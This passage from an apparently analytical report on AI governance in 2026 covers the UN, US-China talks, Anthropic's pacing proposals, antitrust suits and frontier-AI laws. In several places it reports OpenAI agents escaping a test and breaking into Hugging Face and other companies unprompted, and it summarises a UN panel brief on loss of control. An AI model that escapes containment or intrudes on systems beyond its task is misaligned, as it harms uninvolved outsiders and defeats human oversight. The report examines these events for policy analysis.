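Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, asked for nearly the opposite. He wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, developing countries to have more say, and a global framework with broad support as soon as possible. His speech is in Southeast Net's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a Xinhua report from the same day. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to be among governments and based on consensus, which would let any one state block a measure.

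The meeting was a briefing, which is held to hear views rather than adopt rules. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them. American opposition is therefore enough to block a binding decision, even if the other fourteen members want one.

### The American case against common rules

American officials argue that global rules would slow innovation. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made this case in June 2026 at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on the AI supply chain. He said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and offered partner countries "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant that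 a country's independence should rest on its ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, and that it need not build every part of the technology at home.

They also argue that global rules would serve rivals. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticises many international efforts for favouring "burdensome regulations" and being open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party. The administration would rather spread American chips, models and standards together, so that countries adopt American practice when they buy American products. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as a way to set standards without negotiating them. Bessent also considers the lead of American companies the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use.

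The worry about innovation is reasonable for a broad set of rules covering every AI product, which an international body would probably revise slowly. It is much weaker for a narrow duty, such as warning other countries when a system escapes. The worry about rivals depends on whether anyone could check that China was complying. If nobody could, American companies might follow a rule that Chinese companies ignored, but with good checks the rule would restrain both.

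The administration's preferred alternative also leaves other countries with little influence. A country that adopts American AI accepts American choices about how much testing is enough, and it can't vote on them. Few other leaders at the General Assembly were content with that. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of even Xi Jinping, China's leader.

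### The Chinese case for universal rules

Fu told the Council that AI is the common wealth of humanity and should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He said that exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides slow technical progress and hurt the development of small and medium-sized states in particular. He argued that they also split technical standards, which leaves the world with incompatible systems and hidden security risks.

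The argument about standards is persuasive, because a country that wants to know whether a model is safe gains little from two sets of test results it can't compare. But Fu's case also suits China's interests. He said every country has the right to choose its AI technology, products and services according to its needs and the market. If governments accepted this, Chinese companies could sell their models more widely, and the American chip controls would be harder to justify.

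Fu's call for shared governance was also fairly modest. He asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He said humans must keep the final decision over military uses of AI and states should avoid an arms race. But he didn't propose a licence for frontier models, a limit on their training or a pause. Even if nearly every state signed an agreement based on his proposals, Chinese and American developers could still be free to build what they like.

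He spoke in similarly general terms at another Council debate on 24 November. In *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (People's Daily, 2026), he warns that AI could help keep the peace or escalate conflicts, and asks all states to cooperate.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Two days after Kratsios spoke, the US government announced an agreement on AI with China. During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Officials had already held the first round of the AI dialogue earlier in September, as part of trade talks that also covered tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue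 on AI* (2026). The next round is due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

The agreement contains little detail. EconoTimes notes that no public statement explains who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the agreement also includes no commitment to slow development. China calls it an AI dialogue, while the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and says the leaders chose this term. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not just for systems far beyond human ability, so the name does not settle which systems the dialogue covers.

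Even a basic communication channel could be valuable, because a government that detects an intrusion has to decide quickly whether it is an accident or an attack. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese ministry instead, an immediate warning from Washington might have calmed officials in Beijing, but only if they believed it. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He thinks the United States and China still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

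Bessent expected more from November, saying in a speech on the 10th that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed either topic. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, says that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

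By 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Reports of the meeting describe a conversation between the two leaders and mention no separate session on AI among officials. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, while Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

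Bessent described a more definite result the next day, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's account doesn't mention this, though the agreement fits what Fu had told the Security Council. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that appears in neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's. It adds that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

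If Bessent is right, the promise goes further than one Xi made with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. How much further depends on what counts as a major operation and how much the human has to do. An officer is involved whether they spend an hour examining each target or a minute approving a list of a thousand.

The Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes they left unresolved. Bessent sees no conflict, because in his view keeping humans in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". Such a promise is also easy to make for that reason, since neither an alert channel nor a human in the chain of command would much reduce a government's lead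 in AI. A promise to train less powerful systems would reduce that lead, and neither leader has offered one. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The leaders may get another chance in mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. For now, their agreement rests on their word, so either government could let the channel lapse or refuse to use it without breaking a treaty.

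### States without a frontier developer

Most governments cannot license the frontier developers or cut off their chips, and many fear that their citizens will bear the risks of decisions made elsewhere. Australians, for example, had no say in the decision to run the exercise that reached their health statistics. At the General Assembly, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" while they bypassed the UN. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, focused more on the gains. He warned that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it, and announced a global AI hub to apply the technology to climate, health and food security.

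Emmanuel Macron wants every region to have its own computing power and AI models, and the ability to audit the models it uses instead of relying on "a handful of private actors". He also said that France intends to take part in the race to develop frontier models. France would gain influence if it succeeded, but every new frontier developer is another party that could break an agreement on restraint. Seeking influence this way could therefore make the agreement that Barrot asked for harder to reach.

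Other governments have tried declarations. On 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted one stating that AI must stay under human control. By 28 September, a group of heads of state had also issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, responded by demanding pressure on AI companies to immediately limit the use of self-improving AI.

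Neither text is a treaty, which would bind a state once it formally consented, usually through ratification, and let other states hold it responsible for a breach. A joint declaration is a political promise, and a government that ignores it risks only embarrassment. Finland and Norway also have no frontier developer to restrain, so even a binding promise from them would change little about how companies build the most capable systems. The American Declaration on AI Opportunity is not binding either, and its purpose is to encourage development.

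China has gone furthest in building an institution. The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, grew out of a Chinese proposal. Fu calls it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and an open platform, and invites more countries to join. Members of such an organisation accept its founding rules, which can commit them to things like budgets and voting procedures, but Fu mentioned no limits they must place on their AI developers. The organisation could still help poorer members obtain AI and influence the standards they use. It is less likely to restrain a race between the two leading countries, because the United States opposes global governance of AI and would probably not accept it from a body founded by its main rival.

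Governments in these coalitions could do more than sign declarations. The 22 countries could write their principle into law and bar any company from selling AI there unless it gave outside inspectors access to its training as well as its products. A developer would then have to choose between accepting inspection and losing 22 markets. The governments that control steps in chip production could attach similar conditions to new supplies. Both measures would hurt the countries that tried them. Their companies could lose sales or access to the best models, and the United States and China might retaliate. If more governments acted together, each would be harder to punish, and a developer would lose more by refusing.

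## What companies control and how far states can direct them

The conditions governments set for frontier developers usually concern work that officials can't see. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and companies. But a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

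The companies have the models, often well before anyone outside can use them, and know from their own tests what the models can do. They employ many of the people who understand the technology best, and they own or rent the compute. A government can buy compute and hire experts if it is willing to pay for them. But it can learn what an unreleased model does only from the company or its staff.

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The news pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 November, the company announced that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics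 behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Both results mattered to national security, and Anthropic chose when to make them public.

### Regulators who depend on the companies

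Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that knows more and has its own aims. Here the regulator relies on the company to keep the public safe. The company may know that a model can do something dangerous before the regulator knows to ask about it. The company also knows how thoroughly it tested the model's safety, while the regulator sees only the report.

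A company that reports a danger in full may also put itself at a disadvantage, because the regulator may restrict it while a rival that looked less carefully has nothing to report and carries on. Companies will therefore tell a regulator less if it punishes them for reporting dangers. The regulator can rely less on their reports by running its own tests, protecting employees who speak up, or placing its own staff inside companies.

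Employees are already an important source of information. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei has confirmed part of that reporting. A government that learns of such worries from the press will struggle to judge whether they are justified.

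### What slowing down costs

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than they bring in. The companies will owe most of this money whether or not AI keeps improving, so they need paying customers.

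Anthropic's finances show the same pressure on a developer. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The filing also lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter, down from 144%. If it kept growing 47% each quarter, Anthropic would take in $895 billion within two years. Whether the company can afford its commitments therefore depends on whether it keeps growing quickly.

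Investors have become nervous. On 5 November, three days after the filing, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres. The whole sector fell, so Anthropic's slower growth was at most part of the reason. When Anthropic went public later that month, its shares briefly dropped below their initial price of $83.

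On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks, and the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. Slower training need not leave data centres idle, because companies can use the same chips to serve customers with existing models. The main risk for a developer that slows down alone is losing those customers to a rival with a better model.

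### From a staff letter to a lawsuit

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary.

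The letter acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which is the pressure players face in an assurance game. OpenAI, as a company, supported the letter's aim. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Amodei thought that point had come by 12 September. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each frontier developer, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators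 without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, backed the general direction.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but object to rivals doing it together.

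The suit relies on the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Cartel members typically agree to produce less so that prices rise. A joint pause can look similar, since customers would pay the same for models that improve more slowly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) applies the law to a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and resume once it meets safety thresholds. A court is unlikely to find a conspiracy if a developer pauses without an express or implied agreement. If developers sign a contract to notify one another of failed tests and then pause, the agreement is plain, and a court might treat the pause as restricting output.

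Companies therefore face the least legal risk in America when each chooses restraint alone, but rivals can most easily exploit that kind of restraint. The companies could reassure one another with a contract, but plaintiffs could use it as evidence. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs now use against the companies his remark that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, along with Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. This looks like a thin basis for a conspiracy claim, because executives can agree in public that progress should be slower without agreeing on what each of them will do. Even so, a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against going further.

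AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or seeking protection from competitors. Whether the companies need an exemption is debatable, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked several contributors about it in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). An exemption for sharing test results and incident reports would do consumers little harm. One that covered release dates would be riskier, because outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a delay was for safety or profit.

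On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A statute would avoid the antitrust problem more reliably, because companies that each obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another.

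### Amodei's five proposals

On 30 November, Amodei set out what such a statute might contain. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. It proposes five elements for legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes in more detail:

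1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess each frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for risks involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release or an internal training run, following a defined procedure.
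3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with the access of an employee would check that safety practices work as the company describes. Amodei's model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
4. **A speed limit.** A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. This is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow.
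5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards. In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies may spend on making models more capable, but he now prefers this approach because it rewards companies for making models safer.

Parekh notes that the second and fifth proposals together come close to a licence to train. They would also reduce the principal–agent problem, because officials would no longer have to rely on the company's account of its model, though they would still need enough experts to understand what they saw. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh observes that the essay proposes no waiting period, government role or enforcement.

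Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, which gave staff time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

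In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) scorns the 14-day wait, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe thing is to stop. If a self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, which he considers an optimistic assumption, waiting 14 days in each generation would add 12 weeks. The legal limit that Amodei proposes would add 12 to 18 months, enough time for substantial safety research.

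The Straits Times sees the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. The difference is also a rough measure of how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its competitors had to do the same.

### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He means rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't, rather than the term's usual meaning of an agency that has come to serve the industry it regulates. He argues that big developers can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

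Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 4% of it on them, while Anthropic, at its third-quarter revenue rate, would spend 0.03%. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the outcome. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that the company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for pacing. A slowdown could preserve that lead.

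Several of the proposals would hurt Anthropic, though. A mandatory wait on frontier models would slow the leading company most and give others time to catch up. An agency could stop Anthropic's own training runs. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could add stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the law (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted protection from competition would more likely ask for one lenient national rule and immunity from lawsuits.

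The plan is also aimed at frontier models, so it would not cover most of the custom models Sacks mentions. The number of start-ups it covered would depend on the threshold Congress chose. A revenue threshold would exempt start-ups, but it could exempt a small company with a dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. A capability threshold would cover a dangerous model whatever the size of its developer, but a small developer would then have to pay the fixed costs.

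Capture in the older sense, of a regulator by its industry, seems the more serious worry. An agency that decides when a model is safe enough to train would need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. Its staff might come to see the risks as the companies do, even if nobody at the agency or the companies acted in bad faith. Publicly funding independent expertise and publishing the reasons for each decision would help.

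Sacks prefers that companies slow down if they think they should, without asking for anything in return, and that product liability discipline them, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring an agency to approve each model. But courts act after the harm, and a company can pay no more than it owns. If an accident could cost more than the company is worth, the threat of damages is too weak to make the company take enough care.

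### Laws that already bind developers

Congress had passed no new law on frontier AI by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Some states and the European Union already have such laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the state laws. The EU's equivalent rules cover general-purpose models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
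|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
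| EU AI Act | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report incidents | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar to the other two state laws but requires an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required large frontier developers to undergo such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Without an audit, a published framework is only the company's own description of what it does.

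EU and American fines differ far more than the duties they enforce. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter. It could owe roughly $2 billion under the EU's formula. Suppose a company would save $10 million by skipping a test and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. Only a fine above $100 million would make skipping the test a losing choice on average, so the American fines alone would not deter the company, although bad publicity and lawsuits might.

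California and New York let developers decide whether to train or release a model. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a risky model. This power covers models on the European market, so it may not reach a model that an American company keeps for internal research. California asks large developers for regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Amodei's proposals would also extend oversight to internal use, and would let officials act on what they learn.

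Even these laws are not secure. Parekh notes that Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws, though states have kept passing them. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, and their party will control both houses of Congress from January, but the bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay does not cover the rules for frontier models.

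### No shared plan for an accident

Each large developer also has a safety policy that sets the capability levels at which the company must add safeguards or withhold a model, and names who decides. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that these policies focus on what a single company does to prevent harm and contain little about how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. In a crisis, the people in charge would be discussing the response for the first time, or acting without knowing what the others intended.

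The Hugging Face incident is a small example of such a failure. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into at least two outside companies. Amodei writes that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was just as misaligned could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

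Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test or how securely it did so, and it stood to gain nothing from the result. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that ignores it will spend too little on containment, even if it weighs the risks to itself perfectly. Rules for products would not have covered the test, just as they would not have covered the exercise that reached Australia's Medicare statistics. Some reporting laws might not apply either. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and counts a model's deception of its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

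Mengesha thinks companies underinvest in joint preparation because they bear the costs while the benefits spread to everyone. They also have reason to keep their plans vague, since precise commitments limit their later choices and weaken their bargaining position with regulators and rivals. In experiments Mengesha cites, people who had to contribute jointly to avert a disaster stopped cooperating when they didn't know how much was needed, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome. Developers who disagree about where the danger begins are in a similar position.

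Anthropic's existing policy allows it to lower certain required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. This is a rational response to a race, but it means that a careless competitor can lead a careful company to loosen its own rules.

Mengesha proposes a public register of emergency plans. A public authority would describe possible accidents, and developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan saying what they would do, when, and with what resources. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company that failed to follow its plan could forfeit a bond, and one with a good plan might become eligible for government contracts. Nuclear safety and public health have comparable arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries a common scale for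 classifying incidents, and the International Health Regulations oblige countries to report outbreaks within a fixed time.

Nobody has tried such a register for frontier AI. Its advantage is that companies could say how they would respond to a disaster without first agreeing on how likely one is. But a platform like Hugging Face might not be asked to file, and a developer cannot know in advance whom its agents might reach. It would therefore help to add a single contact point for anyone who detects an intrusion by an AI system. The register would also be limited to the jurisdiction of the authority that ran it. An American register would probably not contain Chinese developers' plans, and combining the two sets would require an agreement between the governments or an international body that both accept.

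## What UN bodies can do, and the new bodies proposed

A register combining American and Chinese emergency plans would need a host that both governments accept, and the UN is the obvious candidate. But UN bodies have different powers, and none has the power over AI companies that a national regulator has.

Each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote. Its resolutions on most subjects are recommendations, so a government that ignores one breaks no law, even if it voted in favour. The Assembly can decide matters inside the UN, such as the budget and the creation of new panels. It can also agree on the text of a treaty, but the treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

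The Security Council needs nine votes and no veto to make a binding decision. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. In principle it could also order them to license frontier AI developers, but American opposition at its September meeting makes that very unlikely.

The UN's specialised agencies have their own treaties, budgets and governing bodies, so the General Assembly can't give them orders. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates the use of radio frequencies and publishes technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, produced a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021 and helps governments assess how ready they are for AI. Neither agency can inspect a data centre. The United States, which has authority over most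 frontier developers, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined what states had agreed about AI in the UN and other forums up to mid-2025. Companies and civil society groups take part in the talks, but states still control the agenda, negotiation and implementation. Nearly everything states agree on is soft law, commitments that no court can enforce. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, is typical. Chesterman points out that states committed to making their digital laws comply with international law by 2030, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

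### From the Global Digital Compact to Geneva

Chesterman was the principal researcher for the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI when it drafted its 2024 report. He recalls that when governments discussed new institutions in September 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. They agreed on two inexpensive bodies, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments, and the UN General Assembly created both by resolution on 26 August 2025.

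The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. They serve as individuals, and no UN official has to approve their findings. They write an annual report and shorter briefs on particular issues. They don't cover military AI and may not recommend policies.

Reporters challenged that last restriction when the panel presented its preliminary report on 1 July. According to a UN transcript, one asked why the panel hadn't said whether an international body should examine models before release. Another pointed out that climate scientists had spent decades describing a problem without getting governments to solve it. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and gave the example of the political wrangling over summaries of the UN's climate reports. The restriction probably makes the panel easier for rival governments to trust.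 It also means that the panel's 40 experts could agree that a practice is dangerous but couldn't recommend stopping it.

The preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to children's safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The members wrote it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. According to the report, the United States has 75% of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who is the panel's other co-chair, said that more than 40 instruments for governing AI already exist, but that coordination and independent measurement are lacking.

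The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its purpose, which is to discuss cooperation and share best practices so that AI helps countries develop and narrows digital divides. Preventing a catastrophe is at most part of that purpose. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Even if every absent country was among the 118 that had taken part in none of the seven earlier initiatives, more than 80 of those 118 must have sent delegations.

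The Dialogue produced less than its attendance might suggest. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, said two things would come out of it: a summary that they would write themselves, and an online "AI Partnership Hub" where governments and others can list existing projects and look for partners. The 18-page summary, published on 8 September, describes four areas of emerging agreement. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh the risks and build up their own capacity, and another is that countries remain very unequal in computing power, data and skills. Few governments would object to either statement, and a co-chairs' summary doesn't commit any of them to act.

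In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres asked for common minimum standards for frontier systems and common methods of testing them. He also proposed a pledge by companies to test any system that children can reach, and a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 governments had already nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. The fund may matter most for coordination, because poorer countries would have something to lose by staying outside. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, expected the fund to exist before the next Dialogue but couldn't say how much money it would have.

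That Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a harder task. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities in time for a review of the Compact in September 2027. The first co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers nearly everything a treaty would have to settle. The centre's earlier article, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), explains that the Dialogue has legitimacy because every country can take part, but that this also makes it hard to get beyond what every country already accepts.

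### What the scientists would say about losing control

The scientific panel has no working group on AGI. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn relayed Bengio's account that hypothetical dangers met resistance among the members. Bengio expected the panel to mention that AI systems can deceive people, but to leave out loss of control as a plausible consequence.

Four months later, the panel devoted its first brief to that subject. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises the panel's analysis of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it, all of which had come together in a real system: a misaligned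 goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. The panel concluded that stopping the agents this time did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

The brief separates what happened in July from what might happen later, and it doesn't predict a severe loss of control. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, an Associated Press report (Borenstein, 2026), says the brief warns of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

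Bengio's remark is therefore second-hand evidence of a disagreement in the spring, not of a lasting refusal. That reading is consistent with Ressa's account of how the panel works. She said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence. Until July, the evidence on loss of control came largely from laboratory tests. The break-in was a real case, which probably made agreement easier. But if the panel needs an accident before it can discuss a danger at length, it won't be able to warn governments about a new kind of accident before the first one happens.

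### Four proposals for AGI

The UNCPGA panel reported in May 2025, before the General Assembly had set up the scientific panel or the Dialogue. It wanted institutions that deal specifically with AGI. Two of its four proposals, an observatory and a feasibility study, need little more than an Assembly vote and funding. The other two, certification and a convention, would work only if individual states accepted new duties.

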